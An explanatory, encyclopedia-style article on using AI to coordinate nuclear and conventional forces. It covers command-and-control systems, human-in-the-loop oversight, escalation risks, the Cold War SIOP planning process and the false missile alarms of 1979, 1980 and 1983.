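# AI-enabled synchronisation of nuclear and conventional forces

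## What synchronising nuclear and conventional forces means

AI-enabled synchronisation of nuclear and conventional forces means using artificial intelligence (AI) to help a military fit its nuclear and non-nuclear weapons into one plan, so that their timing, targets and purposes agree. Nine states hold nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine are modernising those weapons while investing in military AI, according to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The United States and some of its allies also want their nuclear and conventional planners to work together. No public evidence shows an AI system coordinating nuclear with conventional strikes today, but militaries already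 use AI for some of the work such coordination would involve.

### The parts of a nuclear force

A state's force architecture is the arrangement of weapons, delivery vehicles, sensors, communications, plans and people through which it could use force. Its nuclear part includes warheads and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. The missiles may be based in silos, on trucks or aboard submarines. Intercontinental weapons can reach a distant enemy's homeland, while theatre nuclear weapons are for use within a region at war. Some delivery vehicles are dual-capable, meaning they can carry either a nuclear or a conventional weapon. Russia's Iskander system, for example, launches short-range missiles that may carry either, and an enemy watching one in flight cannot reliably tell which kind it carries.

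Warning sensors alert a government to a possible attack. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engine, and ground radars then track the missile. In the United States this work is partly automatic. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how the systems detect and track possible launches, while human operators interpret the data and judge whether the threat is real.

The sensors belong to a larger system, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn of attack, support the decision and carry the order to nuclear forces. A retired US Air Force general, Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, distinguishes NC3 from nuclear command and control, which is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. NC3 is the means of exercising it. American doctrine divides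 the command work into five functions:

- force management, which covers assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces
- planning, the writing and revising of plans for using the weapons
- situation monitoring, which gathers and assesses information on forces, possible targets and world events
- decision-making, the review and consultation that come before any use
- force direction, which puts the decision into effect, including a decision to stop an attack or disable a weapon

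The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems that support these functions. Shanahan adds that a "staggering" number of non-nuclear networks, platforms and sensors feed, or could feed, into the nuclear enterprise.

War plans match weapons to targets and set routes and timings in advance, so that a leader in a crisis can choose among prepared options. In the United States, the nuclear plans are the responsibility of Strategic Command, the military headquarters for nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes its mission as deterring "strategic attack" and employing forces as directed. The Pentagon's 2024 definition of a strategic attack includes any nuclear attack, but also a "significant, high-consequence non-nuclear attack" with strategic-level effect. The command's official mission therefore already includes deterring some conventional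 attacks as well as nuclear ones.

Finally, someone must have the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. In France, Russia and the United States the national leader can decide alone; China may require the approval of a collective body, according to SIPRI. Shanahan argues that this decision is supposed to come at the end of a long process involving many systems, and objects to the popular picture of a single dramatic choice. A leader may have minutes to decide if missiles appear to be in flight, and days or weeks in other crises. Much of the coordination with conventional forces would take place in the slower crises, before anyone had fired a nuclear weapon.

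### Integration and synchronisation

Integration covers the organisation, training, equipment and habits that let nuclear and conventional forces work together. Synchronisation is narrower and means aligning both kinds of weapon within one plan.

Synchronising nuclear and conventional forces means coordinating their timing, targets and purpose. In a hypothetical air campaign, conventional missiles destroy the radars along a corridor, and a nuclear-armed bomber may have to fly through it before the enemy repairs the radars. Friendly troops must stay clear of any place the bomber might strike. Purpose is harder to schedule. If the government means the bomber as a warning that could still end the war, a conventional raid on the enemy's leadership that same night would ruin that warning, however well the two missions were coordinated in the air.

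The US military calls planning and operating conventional and nuclear forces together conventional-nuclear integration, or CNI. CNI is broader than synchronisation because it includes preparing conventional units to keep fighting after an enemy has used a nuclear weapon, which a military can do without planning any nuclear strikes. *Conventional-Nuclear Integration to Strengthen Deterrence*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the definition, components and limits of CNI are ambiguous. Wirtz and Larsen, in the *Air & Space Power Journal*, observe that people often describe the American interest in combining the two forces as either CNI or "entanglement". The two terms are better kept separate, because entanglement is the sharing of bases, sensors, networks or weapons between nuclear and conventional forces, so that an attack on one may hit the other, and it can happen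 by accident or to save money, without any joint plan.

CNI responds to a gap that opened after the Cold War. According to CNAS (2020), another Washington think tank, the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific wrote detailed plans for conventional wars with Russia and China but mostly left nuclear weapons to Strategic Command. A conventional war that turned nuclear would therefore have passed from one set of planners to another just as it escalated. The concern extends beyond the United States. CSIS traces interest in CNI to NATO's 2022 Strategic Concept and to talks between Washington and Seoul, and attributes it to adversaries increasingly considering the use of theatre nuclear weapons to win regional wars. In Britain, the Council on Geostrategy's *Deterrence* criticises the country's defence organisation for "arbitrarily" separating the two forces into silos, and proposes joint planning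 as one remedy.

### Where AI could help

Planners are interested in AI because this coordination involves a great deal of data and sometimes allows very little time. AI could help with four tasks.

Combining warning data means merging reports from satellites, radars and intelligence into one picture. This task has the most public examples. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack on North America, has a tool called Pathfinder. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that Pathfinder fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data previously stayed in separate systems. Agahi describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the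 object is a missile.

The second task is planning, which involves choosing a weapon for each target and checking that missions don't interfere with one another. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025) names planning among the areas where AI could make nuclear operations more efficient, provided that people keep the critical decisions. Mishra and Reiner go further and expect that teams of AI programs will probably be able to generate and compare several courses of action "in seconds". Some of their examples of such teams at work are commercial, such as Walmart's system for managing stock and shipping. A retailer can check its plans against results every day, but nobody has comparable data on nuclear war, and Mishra and Reiner list the shortage of military training data among the obstacles.

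The third, routing orders, means getting each instruction to the right unit over whatever links still work. Many links may fail in wartime, and Mishra and Reiner list safe autonomous operation with degraded communications among the problems that remain difficult.

The last task is adjusting timing during operations. If a refuelling aircraft arrives late or a target moves, every mission that depended on it has to shift. This task is the closest to synchronisation in the strict sense. It also leaves people the least time to check a machine's proposal, because the proposal's value lies in its speed.

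None of the four is the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but the first two determine what a leader sees and which options are available.

### Three kinds of AI

"AI" covers several quite different technologies, and arguments about nuclear weapons often run them together.

Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that people wrote in advance, and the same input always produces the same output. Missile-warning systems have long applied such rules to sensor data to identify a launch, then passed the result to a human for validation. Mishra and Reiner say that security planners have historically preferred fixed-rule systems for nuclear work because the systems' reasoning is transparent and engineers can verify it. However, the rules cover only the situations that their writers foresaw.

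A machine learning program derives its rules from examples. Given many past radar tracks, each labelled as a missile or not, it adjusts itself until it can classify new ones. It can find patterns that no one could write down, but it often needs retraining when its surroundings change, and its builders may be unable to explain a particular answer.

Language models acting as agents are the newest kind. A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce and analyse language. An agent also takes actions toward a goal, such as querying a database, running other software, or drafting and revising a plan, with little or no supervision between steps. Shanahan judged the language models of September 2025 "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for tasks such as intelligence analysis in support of nuclear decisions. Models have improved a good deal since then, which weakens the complaint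 about brittleness more than the one about opacity. Shanahan also argued that directing an advanced agent toward a task is far easier than enforcing a list of things it must never do. That argument has held up better, and nuclear operations would need both.

### Human control and escalation

Most military AI near these decisions is decision-support systems, software that analyses information and proposes options to a human who decides. Militaries say a human is "in the loop" when nothing happens until a person approves it, as when an officer must sign off each target that a planning program proposes. A human "on the loop" can only intervene, like the operator of an air-defence battery that fires automatically unless someone stops it.

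Keeping a person in the loop is a weaker safeguard if that person simply agrees with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. SIPRI's paper argues that this bias can occur even when users fully understand how a system works, because they lack the time to assess its output or the data are too complex. On this view, the main danger of decision-support systems is that people remain involved but lose the conditions they need to exercise judgement.

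The larger stakes concern strategic stability, which exists when no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. The relationship between two states whose missile submarines stay hidden at sea is fairly stable, because neither could escape retaliation by attacking first. If one learned to track the other's submarines, perhaps by using AI to analyse sensor data, the other might fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to use them early. SIPRI expects the large, varied arsenals to remain survivable in the near term but considers small ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, more at risk.

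Escalation is the growth of a conflict past a threshold that one side regards as critical. It comes in three kinds.

- Deliberate escalation is intended: a state losing a conventional war fires a nuclear weapon to make its enemy stop.
- Inadvertent escalation is escalation that a state causes without expecting to, usually by crossing a threshold it misjudged: it disables a satellite to cut off enemy troops, and the enemy, whose nuclear forces rely on the same satellite, responds as if its deterrent were under attack.
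- Accidental escalation follows from a mistaken or unauthorised act: a crew launches a missile without orders.

Joint planning could make inadvertent escalation more or less likely. A planner who can see which satellites serve the enemy's nuclear forces may take them off the target list. But once a military is known to run its conventional and nuclear forces from one plan, its enemy has more reason to read a conventional raid as the opening of a nuclear attack. Russia and the United States would have less time than France to discover such a mistake, because they keep forces ready for launch on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons when sensors report an attack, before it lands. France has no such policy.

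### What is publicly known

Two papers published in September 2025 appear to contradict each other on whether AI is in nuclear command systems. Mishra and Reiner say that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state, including the United States, intends to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures. Separating fixed-rule automation from the newer kinds resolves much of the conflict, but not all of it. Strategic Command's 2025 statement to Congress, which Mishra and Reiner quote, refers to opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture", which reads very much like an intention.

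*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the Pentagon had begun using AI in the cybersecurity of NC3, but that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to intelligence analysis, planning and office work elsewhere in the department. American officials consistently say that humans will decide on nuclear use. Under the 2025 statement, a human will be in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Read literally, "informing" would cover the analysis of a radar track, and the statement does not specify how a person would supervise that analysis.

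Governments keep most of the detail secret, so outsiders cannot inspect a complete system, if one exists. They can examine past and present cases that each show one part of it. Cold War planners used computers to coordinate strikes in their war plans, and warning systems raised false alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983. American staffs now plan nuclear and conventional operations together over networks that the two forces partly share. AI has helped choose targets in a conventional war with Iran, China fields missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and researchers have put language models in charge of fictional nuclear states. The Soviet Union went furthest toward retaliation without a leader's order, which today's pledges of human control are meant to rule out.

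## Cold War war plans coordinated by computer

The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), completed in December 1960, was the first comprehensive American plan for nuclear war. It combined the nuclear forces of the Air Force, Navy and Army in one timed attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The plan did not include conventional forces, but it is an unusually well-documented case of a state using computers to help merge separate strike plans, and its planners faced timing problems that a mixed nuclear and conventional plan would also have.

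### Why the plans collided

In the early 1950s the United States had few atomic bombs and little means of delivering them outside the Air Force, so coordination was easy. By 1960 fighter-bombers could carry megaton weapons, and commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific had their own nuclear plans. *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing to President Kennedy, says that about half the targets in those plans belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's bomber and missile headquarters, and the rest to the other commanders. Several commanders often wanted the same target. Their aircraft could also get in each other's way, or arrive just as another commander's bomb exploded.

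The commanders tried to resolve conflicts between their plans at worldwide conferences, and through two coordination centres, in England and Hawaii, that would handle conflicts during a war. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the results in their *Target Coordination and Associated Problems* (1959). Planners had labelled a little over 300 targets, about 13 percent, as duplications. Twining treated this number with caution because some targets might deserve two attacks. He was more worried about the procedure for preventing a wasted second strike, which relied on messages reporting that the first strike had worked. In exercises, these messages often came too late. He concluded that atomic operations should be "pre-planned for automatic execution" as far as possible, with little reliance on communications once the war had begun.

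This moved the coordination into peacetime, along with a good many decisions that a president might have preferred to make later.

The services then fought over who would write the plan. The Air Force had wanted a single command for all strategic nuclear forces. Kent recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that Air Force planners saw they could have a joint plan without settling who commanded the forces, and the Air Force changed its position. It also insisted that whoever kept the target list must have "electronic computing machines of considerable capacity" immediately available, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. In practice, that meant SAC's headquarters in Nebraska. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, objected strongly, but President Eisenhower approved the arrangement in August 1960 and insisted that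 the first strike be simultaneous. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, took charge of the new joint planning staff. By November, the Air Force supplied 146 of its 200 members, according to *Army participation in the NSTL/SIOP*, a Navy memorandum (Blackburn, 1960).

### What the computers did

The planners started with more than 80,000 potential targets and cut them to 3,729 installations. Because one bomb could destroy several neighbouring installations, they needed only 1,060 aiming points. They assigned weapons to each aiming point and gave each weapon a route and an arrival time. This produced a strike timing sheet for every bomber and missile. Burr (2007) concludes in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* that the SIOP was essentially a stack of these sheets.

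People still did most of this work. A Navy investigation in October 1960 found that SAC used computers for "less than 5%" of targeting, far less than SAC had implied when it was bidding for the job. But after visiting Omaha, Eisenhower's science adviser reported in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* that the staff made "extensive use of computers", though the programming could be better. Both accounts may be right if computers did a small but essential share of the work.

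For the next revision, SIOP-63, computers grouped neighbouring installations into "target islands" and found the fewest aiming points that would meet the damage requirements, according to Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964). A planner then took one aircraft or missile, chose an aiming point, studied the defences and sketched a route. If the chance of arrival looked too low, the planner improved the route or tried a different weapon. The staff sent the results to the commands on machine-processed cards, and the commands wrote detailed flight plans, from takeoff to the landing after the strike. A computer then checked the returned plans for conflicting arrival times, so that American weapons wouldn't destroy American aircraft.

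The computers could only work with the requirements that officers set, and these were extreme. In February 1961 Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, that lowering the required probability of severe damage from 90 to 70 percent would halve the forces needed. He said raising it to 99 percent would double them. A simple model gives almost the same result. If each weapon fails independently with probability *q*, then *n* weapons all fail with probability *qⁿ*. A 90 percent chance of success requires *qⁿ* = 0.1, and a 99 percent chance requires 0.01, which is 0.1 squared, so *n* doubles. At 70 percent, *n* falls by nearly half. The first SIOP required up to 97 percent assurance of delivery for about 200 aiming points.

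The plan replaced accidental duplication with a great deal of deliberate duplication. McNamara asked how many weapons the staff's criteria would assign to a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had destroyed with one 22-kiloton bomb. The answer was three 80-kiloton weapons. The criteria counted only blast damage, not fire or radiation, which further raised the number of weapons that seemed necessary.

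The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that the plan had eliminated unplanned duplication and controlled arrival times to avoid conflicts. This is plausible given how the staff built the plan, but the declassified briefing doesn't give the number of conflicts avoided. There was also little outside checking. When the Navy ran its own computer simulation of the plan in 1961, with civilian help, Power responded by stopping the staff's manual war games and having the material destroyed, on the grounds that the Navy had put secrets at risk. The computer study that SAC completed dealt with how many weapons the enemy would destroy before launch. Enemy attack turned out to be the largest cause of pre-launch losses, yet the plan made no specific allowance for bases that failed to survive.

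Planners produced the first SIOP in about four months. SIOP-63 took about eight, from the arrival of new instructions in October 1961 to its approval in June 1962. It came into force that August. The Kennedy administration had asked for five attack options, and an aircraft might have a different target under each. The staff had to assign 1,712 aircraft without additional people, so everyone worked longer days. Computers sped up some steps, but planning for several options added more work than the computers saved.

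### The arithmetic of arriving together

For the effects of several weapons to arrive together, each weapon must start at the planned arrival time minus its own transit time.

| Element | Transit time | Latest start | Recall after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber from a distant base | 8 hours | 04:00 | Possible while the crew can receive orders |
| Aircraft from a carrier | 2 hours | 10:00 | Possible while the crew can receive orders |
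| Ballistic missile | 30 minutes | 11:30 | Not possible |

By the time anyone has to launch the missile, the bomber has been in the air for seven and a half hours.

Planning time adds to the eight hours the bomber needs to arrive. If the staff takes ten hours to write the plan, the earliest joint arrival is eighteen hours after the order. Software that cuts planning to one hour reduces this to nine hours. Cutting planning further, to one minute, saves only another 59 minutes. Beyond that point, a commander who wants a faster attack needs closer bases or faster aircraft, or has to leave out the bombers.

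An early launch is less dangerous if the bombers can be recalled. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) describes a SAC procedure called positive control. Bombers could take off before the president had made a decision and fly to a point outside enemy territory, where they turned for home unless they received a coded order to continue. If the invented flight takes off at 04:00 and reaches that point six hours later, the crew needs the order by 10:00. The takeoff uses fuel and may alarm the enemy, but it does not start a nuclear war.

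To keep the combined attack possible, the president must decide by 10:00, when the bombers must either go on or turn back, even though the missile doesn't need its order until 11:30. If the president waits until 10:30, missiles and carrier aircraft are still available but bombers are not, and the carrier aircraft can be on time only if they took off at 10:00 under the same sort of provisional order.

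A crew that hears nothing by the turning point goes home, but once it has received the order, it carries on without further messages. SAC tested the system on 65 flights in the winter of 1957–58, and 50 succeeded. The study attributes most of the trouble to poor briefing of crews and weaknesses in the supporting facilities, and concludes that the concept is basically reliable. If the order had failed to reach a bomber before the turning point, the bomber would at least have stayed out of the war, although its part of the plan would not have been carried out.

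The SIOP dealt with readiness through "execution options". Kennedy's briefers described fourteen. The first would immediately launch the forces on alert, 1,004 bombers and missiles with 1,685 weapons. With six hours' preparation the number of bombers and missiles rose to 1,658, and with fourteen hours or more to 2,244, carrying 3,267 weapons. (SAC's history lists sixteen options, extending to 28 hours.) The options let a president choose how much of the force to send but offered hardly any choice of targets.

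Changing the timing in mid-operation would have required knowing where everyone was. SAC installed an IBM 704 computer in its underground control centre in 1957 and found that the centre ran 90 minutes behind the force on average, and six hours behind in extreme cases. It asked for a larger system, whose estimated cost rose from $107 million to $388 million in under two years. A study group organised by the Air Force in 1960 doubted that electronics were the right answer to the shortage of time. It preferred a command system that could survive an attack, so that nobody would need to make "snap judgments". It also thought the risk of retaliating on a false alarm was too great, and warning failures two decades later lent some support to that concern.

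### A plan that was hard to change

SIOP-62, the first plan, assigned its earliest weapons to air defences at the edge of enemy territory. Later aircraft would fly through the gaps and bomb the deeper defences on the way to their main targets, a method the planners called "bomb as you go". This was efficient, but each crew depended on the crews ahead of it. If a president cancelled the first strikes, the next aircraft would meet working radars and missiles.

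The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole" and that there was no effective way to rework it quickly after the order had gone out. They said he could hold back strikes on Eastern European countries, except against their defences, and could even order that no direct attacks be made on cities, but that any such partial attack would carry "grave risks".

Some of those risks had little to do with how closely the parts of the plan were coordinated. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aiming points were military, but many of these were near cities, so the Soviet Union might not have recognised a limited attack as limited. Weapons the United States held back might also have been destroyed on the ground. A better computer could have found new routes for the remaining bombers, but this would not have convinced Moscow that the attack would go no further.

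General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, asked Power whether the plan had an option for leaving out China if it wasn't fighting. Power reportedly said he hoped nobody would think of it, "because it would really screw up the plan". Shoup answered that a plan that killed millions of Chinese in a war that wasn't theirs was not a good plan. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that in June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that the full force would kill about 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people and 104 million people in China.

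Eisenhower had demanded an integrated plan, but when he heard about the result, with only weeks left in office, he said that it "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". The historian David Rosenberg has called the plan, SIOP-62, a "technical triumph" and also "an American Schlieffen Plan", after the German war plan of 1914, which was notorious for its inflexibility. During the Berlin crisis, the White House memorandum *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) warned that the concepts behind SIOP-62 might well not suit the situation Kennedy faced.

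SIOP-63 was more flexible, in that a president could spare individual countries or attack only the enemy's nuclear forces. SAC's historians counted as many as 4,000 possible courses of action. But each of the main options was still enormous, and one insider later described them as "five choices for massive retaliation". The historians also expected a nuclear attack to degrade or destroy the communications needed to choose among them. President Nixon asked for limited options, and Burr finds that these became available only in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Computers had improved greatly in the meantime, so the shortage of computing power can't have been the main obstacle throughout. Military commanders had doubted since 1961 that their forces could carry out finely graded attacks, and many didn't want to try.

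### Nuclear weapons beside conventional ones

The SIOP also made it harder to combine nuclear and conventional forces in a regional war. Blackburn complained that regional commanders would lose control of the aircraft they had committed to the plan during the first phase of a general war. These aircraft included F-100 and F-105 fighter-bombers, which could also drop conventional bombs and later did so over Vietnam. While a fighter-bomber was waiting on nuclear alert, it could not give troops air support. SIOP-63 eased this problem by letting regional commanders decide which of their forces to commit.

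The Navy faced the same choice with its aircraft carriers. A carrier assigned fixed targets for the first hour of a nuclear war had to stay within range of them, which made it easier to find and less useful in a limited war elsewhere. Twining therefore wanted to relieve the carriers of these targets and reserve the ships for follow-up nuclear strikes, limited wars and the needs of local commanders. The planners assigned the carriers targets anyway, even though those in the Atlantic would normally be out of range, either off the American east coast or in port.

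The US Army went furthest in reshaping its units. In the late 1950s it reorganised each division into five battle groups, which would spread out to avoid offering a good nuclear target, then close in to exploit the Army's own nuclear strikes. The battle groups proved hard to control and poorly suited to conventional fighting, and the Army abandoned them in the early 1960s. Its larger howitzers could fire nuclear or conventional shells, so the same gunners had to prepare for both. The Army hoped computers would help here too. The September 1960 issue of the U.S. Army Artillery and Missile School's *Artillery Trends* was largely about computers and included an article called "Speeded Nuclear Response Via ADP" (automatic data processing).

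For the Air Force, nuclear and conventional weapons were most closely linked along the route to the target. In the SIOP, nuclear weapons cleared the way for other nuclear weapons. Conventional aircraft can do part of this by jamming or bombing radars and fighting off interceptors, which NATO has called SNOWCAT (Support of Nuclear Operations With Conventional Air Tactics). This spares a government from using nuclear weapons just to open a corridor, but it makes the nuclear mission depend on a conventional raid. The raid has to succeed shortly before the bomber arrives, but early enough for someone to check the result.

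The Soviet Union combined nuclear and conventional forces for a different purpose. In the early 1960s its military expected a war with NATO to be nuclear almost from the start, with tank armies advancing through gaps opened by nuclear strikes. From the later 1960s it also prepared for a conventional opening, in which it would hunt for NATO's nuclear weapons with conventionally armed aircraft, missiles and artillery while its own nuclear units stood ready in case NATO used nuclear weapons first. Anderson and McCue (2021) describe the Soviet Union as combining conventional forces with regional nuclear missiles to try to threaten NATO and split it politically. The United States responded with its own integrated force, which relied on shorter-range nuclear weapons to counter the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

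On paper the Soviet approach was better coordinated, because one General Staff planned for all the services, while the American services had to bargain with each other. But good coordination would also have made the approach more dangerous, because the more efficiently Soviet conventional forces destroyed NATO's nuclear weapons, the more reason NATO had to fire the rest before losing them. Soviet generals had a similar fear about their own forces. In interviews that Burr cites, they recalled expecting an American first strike in a crisis and believing for years that they needed the option to strike before it came.

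## The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Between November 1979 and June 1980, screens in American command centres showed large Soviet missile attacks on four days. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile attack. All five warnings were false, and people caught each error within minutes. But on three of the American occasions, some forces had already begun to react because their procedures called for them to move before the warning was checked. The incidents are directly relevant to using AI to combine warning data because most of the errors arose in the computers between the sensors and the people.

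### How the American system checked a warning

The American system checked its heat-detecting satellites against its ground radars. In their report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this pairing a "critical design feature". A natural heat source that resembles a rocket to a satellite is unlikely to show up as one on radar.

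The false alarm of 3 October 1979 showed the value of a second sensor. A West Coast radar indicated that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the conference call and heard NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system". In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), he described wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the secretary of defense, but held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected a rocket body falling out of orbit.

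Four command posts watched for attacks: NORAD in Colorado, SAC in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and the newest coastal radars fed all four directly. Other radars fed only NORAD, which analysed their data and sent the results to the other three. When data looked doubtful, duty officers held a conference call. If the threat seemed possible, a second-level conference brought in senior officers, who could order steps to protect the forces. A third-level conference would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine calls from January 1979 to June 1980 and another 147 about possible threats. Only four events reached the second level, and none reached the third.

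### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack entered NORAD's live warning system, which automatically sent it to the other command centres. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the event to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. A later National Security Archive collection puts the total shown at 1,400 ballistic missiles.

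NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated, but within a minute officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that their direct feeds didn't match it. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars showed no missiles. By Brown's account, a second-level conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. *November 9, 1979*, a brief Air Force history, reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack.

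By then, ten fighters had taken off from three bases in the United States and Canada, and the president's airborne command post had left without him. Accounts conflict on how the nuclear forces responded. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, while Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* repeats a *New York Times* report of a "low level alert" at missile bases. Brown's account is the closest to the event and was written in secret, which counts in its favour, but he was also defending the system.

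Brown found the episode reassuring on the whole, because people had overridden the computer. He told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had eliminated the chance of a repeat. But investigators never established exactly what had gone wrong. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. That same month, during a trial of a new radar, a simulated target was again mistaken for a real one, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980). The mistake did no harm because the radar was not yet in service. The more lasting remedy was a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

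The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately to Carter that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Smith's *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article on a US Space Force site, claims that Soviet forces detected the American alert and responded in kind. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), however, finds it unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed the alert before newspapers reported it.

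### June 1980: a faulty circuit

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In May 1980 a 46-cent circuit began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and showed no missiles, and NORAD had no way to see what it was sending to the other command posts.

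On 28 May the fault put 2,020 missiles on SAC's screen for six seconds and 9,000 on the screen in Maryland. Nobody raised the alert. The fault returned on 3 June, at about 2:26 in the morning in Washington. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter, and the Senate inquiry together give this sequence:

| Minutes after first false display | On the screens | Reaction |
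|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | SAC calls NORAD, which has no sign of a launch |
| Under 2 | | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 missiles, and soon 220 that have "already impacted" | Duty officers' conference, then a second-level conference |
| 32 | | Second-level conference ends; SAC ends its alert a minute later |

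Staff at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. But the reactions continued. The Pentagon's duty officer called the second-level conference to close the incident, according to Hart and Goldwater, but the conference set off further procedures. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

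The alarm may have come close to reaching the president. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, recalled Brzezinski saying that Odom called him at 3 a.m. to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. If the story is accurate, the White House heard about the alarm before it heard that duty officers doubted it. Gates dated the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, places them on 3 June 1980, which fits the hour and the numbers better.

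On 6 June NORAD was running the same equipment to try to reproduce the fault, and it recurred. A software check installed after the previous alarm failed to stop the false messages. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD quickly declared that it had no confidence in the displays, but SAC stayed on alert for 17 minutes.

In *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), the defense secretary explained why SAC reacted to such implausible numbers. It no longer kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air, so it had to ready those on the ground at any sign of missiles or risk losing them. Starting the bombers' engines was easy to reverse, and Hart and Goldwater thought it prudent. The danger was how Moscow might interpret it. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and start one of their own, a Pentagon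 official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been in any way close to nuclear war. GAO wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", a weaker claim that is compatible with theirs. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the outcome depended partly on luck, since officials might have gone further if the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a period of high tension. Such a test had led to a second-level conference that March. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible landing area of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, but it came down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

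The repairs were fairly simple. NORAD changed the format of its line-check messages and added a screen showing what it was sending out. SAC changed its rule so that, under most conditions, the duty officer would compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the crews.

### September 1983: five missiles

The Soviet case is much less well documented, and much of the familiar story comes from interviews that the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, gave years later. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow that received data from the Oko early-warning satellites. A siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". Four more alarms followed, and the computers changed their message from "launch" to "missile strike", as Petrov told the BBC (quoted in Fratus, 2021). Three weeks earlier the Soviet military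 had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were tense.

Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL. He judged it false and did not report an attack. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, attributes the alarm to the system misreading unusual sunlight through clouds, and adds that Petrov was later reprimanded for not following protocol. As far as is publicly known, Soviet forces took no step comparable to SAC's bombers starting their engines.

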